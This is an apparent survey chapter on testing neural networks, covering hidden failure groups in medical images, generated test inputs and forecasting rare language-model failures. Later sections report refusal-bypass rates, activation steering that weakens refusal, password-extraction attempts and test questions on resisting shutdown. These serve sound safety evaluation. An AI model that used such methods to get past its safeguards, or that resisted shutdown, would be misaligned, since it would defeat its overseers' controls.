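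The COGS scores are far higher than those of 2020, but both models still fail most of the SCAN tests with longer sequences. When the fine-tuned models were wrong, they often reproduced a pattern that was frequent in training. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency. It mainly improved the models' first answers. Their success rate within many attempts stayed about the same, so they could often already produce the correct output before reinforcement learning. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and the scores do not show what the strongest models can do.

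Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, traced many failures on COGS to a lack of variety in the training data. Transformers trained from scratch can usually handle a known word in a new position, but not a known phrase structure in a new position. For instance, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training, and the test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." COGS has many different nouns but few ways of building a noun phrase. Moisio and colleagues made new versions of the benchmarks that varied the number of ways to build one, and found that this kind of diversity helped with new structures as much as diversity of words helped with new words.

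Some researchers object that tests of new structures are unfair. According to Moisio and colleagues, who consider the standard too strict, Geiger and colleagues (2019) hold that a test is fair only if the training set shows every form of argument that a rule can take. Otherwise, the data do not determine the right answer. For example, a grammar in which "on the plate" can follow only an object fits the COGS training sentences as well as English grammar does. This makes a learner's failure easier to excuse, but a system for understanding English still has to handle sentences in which the phrase follows a subject.

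### Kinds that pretraining has already covered

A test can withhold inputs only from the data its designers control. Llama and Qwen learned from large amounts of text before Fu and Liu fine-tuned them, and English text has many subjects like "the pizza in the oven". Moisio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jabbar and colleagues in which pretrained language models had no trouble with this structure. The rise in COGS scores since 2020 therefore does not show that transformers have become better at combining parts in new ways. The benchmarks may also have leaked into the pretraining data.

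Similarly, an image model trained on billions of web pictures has almost certainly seen a Great Pyrenees, so Living-17 would no longer test it on missing subtypes. A developer could still use the test to check whether the model keeps its broader knowledge after fine-tuning on bloodhounds and Pekinese. To study inputs missing from all of a model's training, researchers have to train from scratch, as in the BREEDS and car experiments, or create inputs that cannot have been in the pretraining data.

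In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) withheld both subtypes and combinations. They invented a small programming language, MicroPy, and trained a 59.5-million-parameter transformer to execute randomly generated programs one step at a time. They then tested it on 252 human-written programs for tasks such as multiplying binary numbers and solving logic puzzles. The network predicted every token correctly, although the longest run took 7,552 steps and the training programs took at most 128. A network that got 99.9 percent of steps right would complete that longest run about once in 1,900 attempts.

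Xu and colleagues designed the experiment so that each step would be familiar. A separate procedure deleted the intermediate work after each completed part of a calculation, which kept the input to each step short, and the random training programs covered every type of operation in the tests. When they instead used training programs without calls to functions that take no arguments, the network made seven errors over 3,544 steps of a program with such calls. All seven were close to those calls, and the program failed. The 252 test programs cover only six tasks, and many differ only in their inputs. The result shows that a transformer can combine known steps into much longer new programs almost perfectly if training includes every kind of step.

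### From the gap to errors in use

In real use, subtypes missing from training would make up only part of the inputs. If their total probability were $m$ and they were as hard as the unseen ImageNet subtypes, ResNet-50's accuracy would be $91.0-30.3\,m$ percent. This would be 85.8 percent with the 17 percent missing mass of the Zipf example, and 90.7 percent with a missing mass of 1 percent. But the missing subtypes that occur in real use may be easier or harder than those withheld in a test.

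One reason to expect a smaller gap in use is that withholding subtypes makes the training data less varied. BREEDS withholds half the subtypes of every class, whereas a developer would train on all of them. Networks handle new subtypes better after training on more subtypes, so the developer's network should do better on subtypes missing from the full dataset than the tested network did on the withheld ones. Withholding one subtype at a time would better match what a developer does, but it would require a separate training run for each subtype.

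Other differences could make the gap larger. BREEDS withholds subtypes at random, while a real sample mostly lacks rare ones, which may look less like anything in training. The withheld pictures also come from the same collection as the training pictures. A subtype that is missing because nobody could photograph it safely, or because it occurs only at night, may also differ from the training sample in its lighting and surroundings.

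## Finding weak groups and generating missing test inputs

A test that withholds subtypes works only if someone knows what the subtypes are. Most test sets have no subtype labels, so a network can fail on a whole group of inputs while its average accuracy looks good. A tester can search the existing test inputs for such groups, but has to collect or create examples of any kinds of input that the test set lacks.

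### Hidden stratification in medical images

A diagnosis such as "lung cancer" covers groups of tumours that look very different from one another. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognized groups like these within a labelled class. They measured its effect in three collections of X-rays.

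The usual measure of such networks is the AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with the condition gets a higher score than a random one without it. A network for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1 percent of 643 fractures. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by location and appearance. The network had found only 91.1 percent of the cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0 percent of the fractures that the radiologist called subtle. Cervical fractures were 13 percent of the cases but, going by these figures, more than half of the roughly 12 fractures missed.

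The most dangerous failure was in detecting collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The network had apparently learned to use the drain, which is easy to see, as a sign of a collapsed lung. Patients without drains are untreated, so a missed diagnosis can be fatal for them.

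Weak groups can be common. In a collection of bone X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", 43 percent of the cases showed degenerative joint disease, and the network's AUC for them was only 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. The signs of the disease are subtle, and only 60 percent of these cases were labelled "abnormal". Only 11 percent of the cases had metal implants, but implants are easy to see, and the network's AUC for those cases was 0.98.

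A radiologist noticed the problem with chest drains while looking through the network's errors. Such an audit can reveal groups that nobody thought to label, but a rare group produces few errors and is easy to overlook. Labelling groups in advance avoids this, but only covers groups that someone has thought of. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for a separate evaluation of each relevant group, which requires records of patients, scanners and medical findings. The mammography study *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that a network more often missed abnormalities with distorted tissue structure. Because groups overlap, the study had to rule out breast density, race and age as explanations.

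Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering the test images according to the network's internal features. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where only 17 percent of the cases in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84 percent in a cluster with few errors. On the bone X-rays, the clusters hardly separated the known groups.

### How Domino finds and describes groups

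*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that clusters test inputs by both content and error, then describes each cluster in words. The method needs a trained classifier and labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.

1. **Embed.** A network such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. CLIP does the same with text, and it places an image close to text that describes it.
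2. **Cluster.** A statistical model sorts the images into groups whose members have similar embeddings, similar correct labels and similar predictions.
3. **Describe.** For each group, the method averages the embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then picks the best-matching phrase from a list of thousands. Without the subtraction, the phrase for a group of birds might simply be "bird".

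The clustering step chooses the groups $S_1,\dots,S_k$ that maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its correct label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much errors count relative to content. Suppose that a misclassified picture fits two equally large groups equally well in content and label. The classifier makes this particular error on 80 percent of the pictures in group A and 5 percent of those in group B. With $\gamma=0$, the picture is equally likely to belong to either group. With $\gamma=1$, the odds favour A by 16 to 1, and with $\gamma=10$ by about a trillion to one, so that content hardly matters.

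To test this, Eyuboglu and colleagues constructed 1,235 cases with a known weak group in photographs, chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. In some cases the group was rare, making up 1 to 10 percent of its class. In others it had many wrong labels or lacked a feature that usually accompanied the class. Domino found 36 percent of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare groups in photographs, its first suggested phrase was the group's name or a synonym 35 percent of the time, and the name was among its first ten phrases 57 percent of the time.

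The choice of embedding made a large difference. Eyuboglu and colleagues took the ten images that most clearly belonged to a discovered group and counted how many came from the real weak group. With photographs and trained classifiers, this share was almost 15 percentage points higher for CLIP than for the classifier's own features. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that a classifier's own features can be a poor basis for this search because training makes the network insensitive to details that seem irrelevant to the label, such as how an X-ray was taken. Failures caused by those details may then be hard to see in its features.

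*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares Domino with a new method that works only with networks that first predict features people can name, such as "blonde hair", and then infer the class from those features. On such networks, 41 to 86 percent of the top ten images in Domino's groups came from the real weak groups, depending on the dataset and how the network was trained. The new method reached 78 to 100 percent. It can also reveal rare combinations. In one task, a network had to add two handwritten digits, and 90 percent of the pictures showing two 1s were red. The network recognized both digits in the uncoloured pictures of two 1s but got the sum wrong. Its training pictures often had a 1 on either side, but seldom two uncoloured 1s together.

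### False discoveries

Both comparisons match each real weak group with the discovered group that fits it best, so any number of other discovered groups can be false without lowering the score. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, also counted false groups. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained networks on wrong labels for certain combinations of features, so that the networks failed on those combinations and were about 99 percent accurate on everything else. Domino found 64 percent of the weak groups. Among networks for which it found at least one real group, 7 percent of the groups it reported were false.

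On photographs, Domino found only 38 percent of the weak groups, even with a more lenient criterion. Plumb and colleagues could not count false groups there, because a network trained on photographs also has weaknesses that nobody planted. All the methods they tested found a smaller share of the weak groups when a network had more of them.

A group can also mislead about where the network is weak, even when all its pictures fit one description. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a network that gets 90 percent of pictures of zebras with people right. A method that searches for errors may return only the other 10 percent. Every picture in that group shows zebras with people, and the network got them all wrong, so the group wrongly suggests that the network has particular trouble with such pictures.

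Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw wrong conclusions from such groups. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 pictures and asked them to describe where the network fails. They then gathered new pictures that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object. Of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, 73 percent were correct, compared with 35 percent of those based on randomly chosen errors.

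More than a quarter of the Domino descriptions were therefore wrong. Across Domino and a second method, 61 percent of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60 percent of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, so a good fit did not indicate that a description was correct. For three quarters of the groups, at least one of three students described the group differently from the others. Automatic descriptions can fail more obviously. Konforti and colleagues report that Domino's describing step attributed errors on a group of women's faces to "man". A developer should therefore test the network on new pictures that match a description before paying for more data on that group.

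### Rendering, editing and writing new inputs

Group discovery can't find a weakness on night pictures if the test set contains no night pictures. Testers can create missing inputs with several methods, which differ in what they let testers control and in how they keep the label correct.

A rendering engine draws a picture from a scene description. The tester can change the camera, the lighting or one object and keep everything else fixed, as CMA-Search does to find errors close to a correctly classified view. The label comes from the scene description, so it is nearly always right unless the object is hidden or outside the frame. But the engine can show only objects and effects that someone has modelled, and a network's errors on rendered pictures may differ from its errors on photographs.

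A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. It can also edit a photograph, for instance by turning day into night, and the edited image keeps much of the detail of the real scene. The tester reuses the original photograph's label, which is wrong if the edit removed or changed the object.

People can also write new examples by hand. A *contrast set* consists of an existing test example and slightly changed versions of it, usually with a different correct answer. For example, "There is hardly a dull moment in this film" might become "There is hardly an exciting moment in this film". A model that calls both reviews positive must be wrong about one of them. The labels are usually reliable because the writers choose how the meaning changes and label the result. But the work is slow and covers only what the writers think of. Models can do some of this work. *Discovering Failure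 Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained a model to write questions that another model would get wrong, and used a further model to check the answers. This method found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative.

The easiest method is to have a program apply a fixed alteration to existing inputs, such as blurring a picture or swapping letters. *Exposing and addressing the fragility of neural networks in digital pathology* (2022) used such alterations to make 274 test sets of tissue images. An altered set can show which difference causes a failure, which is harder to learn from another hospital's data because they differ in many ways at once.

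| Method | What the tester controls | Source of the label | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering | Each object, the camera and the light | Scene description | Pictures unlike photographs |
| Editing by a diffusion model | Overall conditions, such as night or rain | Copied from the original | The edit changes the object |
| Writing by hand | Meaning | The writer | Few examples, limited by imagination |
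| Fixed alteration | Type and strength of the change | Copied from the original | Changes that do not occur in use |

### Filling a gap with generated night pictures

Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, built a pipeline for evaluators who have a test set but don't know what a model trained on. It looks for gaps in semantic factors, which are conditions such as weather or time of day that change a picture's appearance but not its label. They tried it on two sets of test pictures, each including only 100 taken at night. One had 964 wildlife-camera pictures for testing whether a model could tell if an animal was present, and the other had 1,100 driving pictures for testing whether it could locate objects.

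The pipeline has four steps:

1. A model trained on images and text compares each picture with short descriptions of opposite conditions, such as day and night, and assigns the closer one. About 95 percent of the wildlife pictures it labelled "night" were night pictures, and it found about 95 percent of all the night pictures. For driving, both figures were 98 percent.
2. The pipeline clusters the pictures by the tested network's internal features. If most pictures with a given condition fall into one cluster, the condition probably affects the network. For night wildlife pictures the share was 79 percent, and the next highest was 60 percent, for winter.
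3. A diffusion-based editor turns day pictures into night pictures.
4. The generated pictures go into the test set only if their features are closer to those of real night pictures than the day pictures' features are, and if they fill more of the feature space.

Hashemi and colleagues then compared a network trained only on day pictures with one trained on both day and night. Higher scores are better.

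| Test set | Trained on day only | Trained on day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, original | **0.705** | 0.694 |
| Wildlife, with generated night pictures | 0.591 | **0.642** |
| Wildlife, with more real night pictures | 0.603 | **0.645** |
| Driving, original | **0.467** | 0.462 |
| Driving, with generated night pictures | 0.403 | **0.417** |
| Driving, with more real night pictures | 0.427 | **0.443** |

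The network that had never seen night pictures scored slightly higher than the other on both original test sets, but lower on real and generated night pictures. On real night wildlife pictures, it scored 0.073 and the other network scored 0.445. On generated ones, they scored 0.100 and 0.452, so the generated pictures closely reproduced the real weakness.

This success depended on real night pictures. Hashemi and colleagues trained the editor on day and night pictures from the same collections, because a general image editor with handwritten instructions had given poor results. The second step also needs at least a few night pictures in the test set, so an evaluator with none could not have used the pipeline in this form. An evaluator with many labelled night pictures would not have needed it, because they could have added those pictures to the test set directly. The method is most useful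 when night pictures are available but unlabelled, because the editor can learn without labels and each generated picture keeps the label of the day picture it was made from.

The fourth step checks pictures in bulk, so it would not detect a single picture in which the animal had disappeared into the dark. It is also an imperfect guide to whether the pictures are useful. When Hashemi and colleagues used an editor trained on the other collection, the generated driving pictures scored poorly on the feature measures, but the comparison between the two networks hardly changed.

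### Altering a picture and a question together

Testers often check one change at a time. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) examined how much this misses in models that answer questions about pictures. They altered 1,500 picture-question pairs. They changed the pictures' blur, noise, compression, brightness or contrast, and gave the questions typing errors, wrong neighbouring keys, scanning errors, irregular spacing or irregular capitals. Each type of change had four strengths, which gave 40 tests that changed only the picture or only the question, and $5\times5\times4\times4=400$ that changed both. Many of these inputs are corrupted versions of common ones, but a blurred photo with a mistyped question is an ordinary input for an assistant on a phone.

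In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred or only the question contained scanning errors, but answered "brown" when both were altered.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed the original and all 40 single tests | 540 | 658 |
| Share of their joint tests that failed | 0.51% | 0.42% |
| Share of these questions with at least one joint failure | 28.7% | 25.8% |
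| Share with a failure elsewhere, after also passing all 25 joint tests at full strength | 14.1% | 11.4% |

The two failure rates are compatible because each question was put through 400 joint tests. At a rate of 0.51 percent, a question fails about two of them on average. If failures were independent, about 87 percent of the questions would fail at least one test ($1-(1-0.0051)^{400}$). Only 28.7 percent did, because failures cluster, with an average of seven per affected question. A larger set of tests would raise that share. The probability of a wrong answer on a randomly chosen joint test was about half a percent, so 28.7 percent is not a user's chance of getting a wrong answer.

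A model can pass the strongest alterations and still fail weaker ones, partly because Wan and Wang drew the random edits separately for each strength, so a weaker alteration can hit a more important word. With 25 joint tests per question, an order based on the failures of other models found about 80 percent of the affected Qwen questions. Starting with the strongest alterations found 65 to 68 percent, and covering every pair of settings, as software testers recommend, found 53 to 57 percent. The models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the strongest current models.

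### Checking that a generated failure is real

A wrong answer to a generated input is a failure only if the input belongs to the domain and its label is correct. Suppose that an alteration changes the correct answer for a share $v$ of the inputs, and that the model gives the new correct answer in those cases. If the model's real error rate on the other inputs is $e$, the measured error rate is

$$e(1-v)+v.$$

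With $e=1$ percent and $v=2$ percent, this is almost 3 percent, and two thirds of the recorded failures are correct answers.

Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, measured how often apparent failures are false. They altered pictures by changing the codes that an image generator uses to represent them, and they rewrote the accompanying text. Before receiving the tested model's output, a second model compared each altered input with the original to check whether the correct answer was still the same. It confirmed 81.7 percent of the apparent failures. In the others, the alteration had changed the correct answer or spoiled the input, or the tested model had given a correct answer that was not on the list of accepted answers.

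People who checked samples of the failures that passed the automatic check agreed that 88.8 to 94.6 percent of them were failures. So of 1,000 apparent failures, about 817 would pass the automatic check and roughly 725 to 773 would be real.

Altering both a picture and its text requires an extra check, because two changes that each preserve the correct answer can change it when combined. Duan and colleagues attribute a failure to the combination only if the model answers correctly for the original pair, the altered picture with the original text, and the original picture with the altered text. Checks on these three inputs and the combined one rejected 22.5 percent of the apparent joint failures. All four inputs use pictures that have been encoded and decoded, because that alone can change a picture's colours, the number of objects or the writing in it.

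Wan and Wang altered questions using rules that leave numbers, negations and short words unchanged. Two people checked 300 altered questions and found that all kept their meaning. With 95 percent confidence, at most 1.3 percent of such questions change meaning. Because only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of joint tests failed, this check can't rule out changed meaning as the cause of those failures. The single tests are better evidence, because the model had already answered the same altered question correctly with the original picture. Wan and Wang also reviewed 71 of the most doubtful failures and confirmed 57. Four were correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and the rest were unclear. When they reran all the Qwen models' joint failures, about 90 percent recurred.

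These checks establish whether the label is right, but they are much weaker evidence that the input could occur in use. A picture can have an obvious correct label and still contain lighting that no camera would record. The tester also chooses how many inputs of each kind to generate, so the error rate on a generated test set is not an estimate of the true error.

Photographing the actual condition avoids these doubts about realism, and artificial alterations can help decide which pictures to photograph. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took images that 44 classifiers had labelled correctly, corrupted them artificially, and ranked them by the probability each classifier still gave the correct class. They then compared the rankings with results on new photographs of the same images, taken from a screen or a print. Under mild conditions,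 the 20 percent of images with the lowest probabilities included 67 percent of the failures on screen photographs and 45 percent of those on prints. Ranking by confidence on the unaltered images found 58 and 36 percent, and a random choice would have found about 20 percent.

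## Estimating failures too rare for a test set to contain

Generated test inputs can reveal a failure but not how often it will happen in use. A random test set can be used to estimate a failure's frequency, but only if the failure is common enough to appear in the set. If a language model answers 3,000 random test queries without a mistake, the 3/n rule still allows an error rate of one in a thousand, which would mean a million failures if the model went on to answer a billion queries.

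### The riskiest of many queries

A language model picks each word at random from a set of probabilities, so the same query can lead to different answers. Let the risk of a query be the probability that the model answers it with an unwanted output, and let $F(\tau)$ be the share of queries whose risk is at most $\tau$. The probability that $n$ independent queries all have a risk of at most $\tau$ is $F(\tau)^n$, so the probability that at least one exceeds it is

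$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

Suppose that one query in a million has a risk above 50 percent, so that $F(0.5)=0.999999$. The chance of meeting at least one such query is about 1 percent in a test of 10,000 queries and 63 percent in a deployment of a million. A billion queries would include about a thousand of them.

Small risks add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unwanted output, the chance of at least one such output is 63 percent.

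*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing one answer per query can miss many failures. The study gave five models 313 requests that a model should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent. A model can therefore have a measurable risk of failing on a query that it handled correctly once, and these small risks give information about failures that the test did not produce.

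### Extrapolating from the highest risks

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the risk $p$ of every test query.
2. Convert each risk to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with the risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate the share $S(\psi)$ of all queries that score higher, and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$.
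4. Extend the line to the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, which is $\psi_n=-(\ln n+b)/a$, and convert this score back to a risk.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a risk above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a risk above $10^{-4}$. If the scores follow a straight line, the size of the exponent is multiplied by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here it falls from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two thirds for each further tenfold increase.

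| Share of queries with a higher risk | Risk | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 45% | Forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest of a great many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel family, for which

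$$S(\psi)=1-\exp\!\big(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\big)\approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

when $\psi$ is large. The logarithm of this expression is a straight line with slope $-1/\beta$. They chose this family partly by analogy with the power laws that relate a language model's loss to the amount of training. The theory does not guarantee that the ten highest scores in a small test are far enough into the tail for the line to hold.

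### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics on which a model should refuse to help. They measured risk as the probability of one fixed unwanted answer, which they could compute in a single pass through the network. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They also examined the chance of at least one unwanted output, simulating deployments of up to 500,000 queries by sampling from the 100,000 with replacement. A second experiment used 100,000 different sets of instructions for an AI assistant, along with questions that had two possible answers, one of them undesirable, such as resisting a shutdown.

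The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk, 19 topics | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Share of queries above a given risk, 19 topics | 0.80 | 3.66 |
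| Chance of at least one unwanted output, 19 topics | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Highest risk, two-answer questions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of queries above a given risk, two-answer questions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.67 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 47, so the forecasts of the highest risk on the 19 topics are rough. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries lowered their average error from 2.02 to 1.34 but hardly reduced the error of the baseline, which is fitted mostly to ordinary queries. The errors for two-answer questions are small partly because the probability of either answer seldom varies by many orders of magnitude.

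The fixed answer is only a stand-in for all the ways a model could give the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. The method's forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest risk in deployment equals the highest risk in the test. When the highest risk was below 50 percent in the test but above it in deployment, the method forecast this three times out of four.

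The forecasts of the highest risk covered deployments at most 900 times the size of the test. Forecasting for a billion queries from a test of 1,000 means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the line holds that far out. In another experiment, which compared two models for generating test queries, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, more so for larger deployments.

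### Measuring small risks with fewer samples

Sampling full answers is expensive. If a query has a risk of one in 10,000, then 500 sampled answers contain no unwanted output 95 percent of the time. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If $p(y)$ is the original model's probability of answer $y$ to a given query, $q(y)$ the altered model's probability, and $h(y)$ is 1 for an unwanted answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated risk from $k$ answers is

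$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose only one answer is unwanted, and the original model gives it with probability 0.0001 and the altered model with probability 0.5. Each time the altered model gives that answer, it counts as $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$ of a failure. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered model will contain it, so the estimate is $250\times0.0002/500=0.0001$, the original model's true failure rate.

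With real answers, the ratio $p/q$ varies, and a few answers with very large ratios can dominate the estimate. The altered model must therefore fail often but otherwise stay close to the original. Angell and colleagues weaken the original model's tendency to refuse by changing its internal activations along one direction. They can also mix the altered model's word probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few words. They choose the strength of each change using a tenth of the queries.

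The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and the reduction was larger for rarer behavior. For failure rates below about one in 10,000, however, 10,000 ordinary samples usually contain at most one failure, so they can't confirm the published estimates, one of which is five in a trillion. If the altered model hardly ever produces some type of unwanted answer that the original produces, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't show the error.

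Because each estimate took less computation, Angell and colleagues could measure the effect of wording. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing the meaning. For one request, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from about one in a million to 19 percent in the riskiest rewording. A low risk for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low for others, much as a network can classify one view of an object correctly and misclassify a similar view.

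They then used the risks of 30 percent of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70 percent. They estimated $F(\tau)$ as the share of tested queries with a risk of at most $\tau$, and the predictions from the formula $1-F(\tau)^n$ were close to the actual results. This was an easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and both groups appear to have contained rewordings of nearly every request. The method also doesn't fit a tail, so the estimated $F(\tau)$ is 1 for any $\tau$ above the highest tested risk, and the predicted chance of exceeding that $\tau$ is zero for any number of queries. Predicting higher risks requires an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues. Their extrapolation could use these more realistic risk estimates in place of the probability of a fixed answer.

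### Rare outputs from random inputs

A model that always chooses the most probable word can also fail rarely, if only rare inputs cause the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the problem of measuring such failures low-probability estimation. Given a model $M$ and a known distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs, the task is to estimate

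$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[M(x)=t\big]$$

for a particular output word $t$, when the probability is too small for random sampling. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, small enough to run on $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, random inputs per distribution. This gave them nearly exact answers for most of the words they tested, whose probabilities lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

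They compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the model produce the word, then corrects for how much more often the search finds them than random sampling would. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and uses its internal activations to estimate how often it would produce the word. One version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the activations for each input into a part that makes the word more likely and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder, so 10,000 inputs yield 100 million combinations.

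This assumes the two parts are independent. Suppose the model outputs a word only if both parts have unusual values, each of which occurs in one input in 10,000. The probability of that output is $10^{-8}$ if the parts are independent, $10^{-4}$ if the unusual values always occur together, and zero if they never do.

Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both better than plain sampling. But they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a measure of error that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no input that produced the word, so its estimate was zero.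 Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one activation in ten reaches a first level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, six levels are enough to measure a probability of one in a million. The levels are based on how close the word comes to being the model's top prediction, and the method generates new activations at each level from a distribution fitted to real ones. Its estimates were less biased than those of quadratic logit decomposition but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method was more accurate for the one- and four-layer models and about as accurate for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition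 did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

Both activation-based methods can count combinations that no real text would produce. The ranking may also not hold for the large models people use, because the models tested were tiny and the inputs were strings of independently chosen words, unlike real queries.

### Changed queries and curved tails

Jones and colleagues assume that test and future queries come from the same distribution, but users may change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and people who want to misuse it will keep the wordings that work. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, measured the effect of such a change with a model that had to keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest type of attempt to extract the password and the deployment contained the other types, the squared error of the forecast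 more than quadrupled. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their highest risks, if the deployment is large enough.

Even if the queries don't change, the tail may not be straight. The forecast is too low if the scores of the riskiest queries rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off. Schwarzer and Niekum separate this effect from noise in the top few scores, which by itself usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. That agrees with Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts of the highest risk were too high about two thirds of the time.

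Schwarzer and Niekum, however, found the opposite on real user prompts marked as toxic. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They measured risk as the probability that an answer begins with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a deployment of only 2,050 prompts. All the prompts came from one collection, so the eleven failures are not independent. But Jones and colleagues' queries on each topic all came from one model following one set of instructions. Real prompts are more varied, and a mixture of many kinds is less likely to have a single straight tail.

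### A kind of query that no test contains

The most serious failure occurs when the model behaves differently on a rare kind of query than on anything in the test. Suppose that ordinary queries follow the line in the earlier example, and that one query in a million belongs to a kind for which the risk is 90 percent. A test of 10,000 queries contains none of this kind 99 percent of the time. Extending the line through its highest scores gives a forecast of 6.5 percent for the worst risk in a million queries, but there is a 63 percent chance that the worst risk is at least 90 percent. A model without the flaw would have produced the same test scores, so no method that uses only these scores can distinguish the two models. Knowing the missing mass would not distinguish them either, because it measures how common the missing kinds are, not how the model behaves on them.

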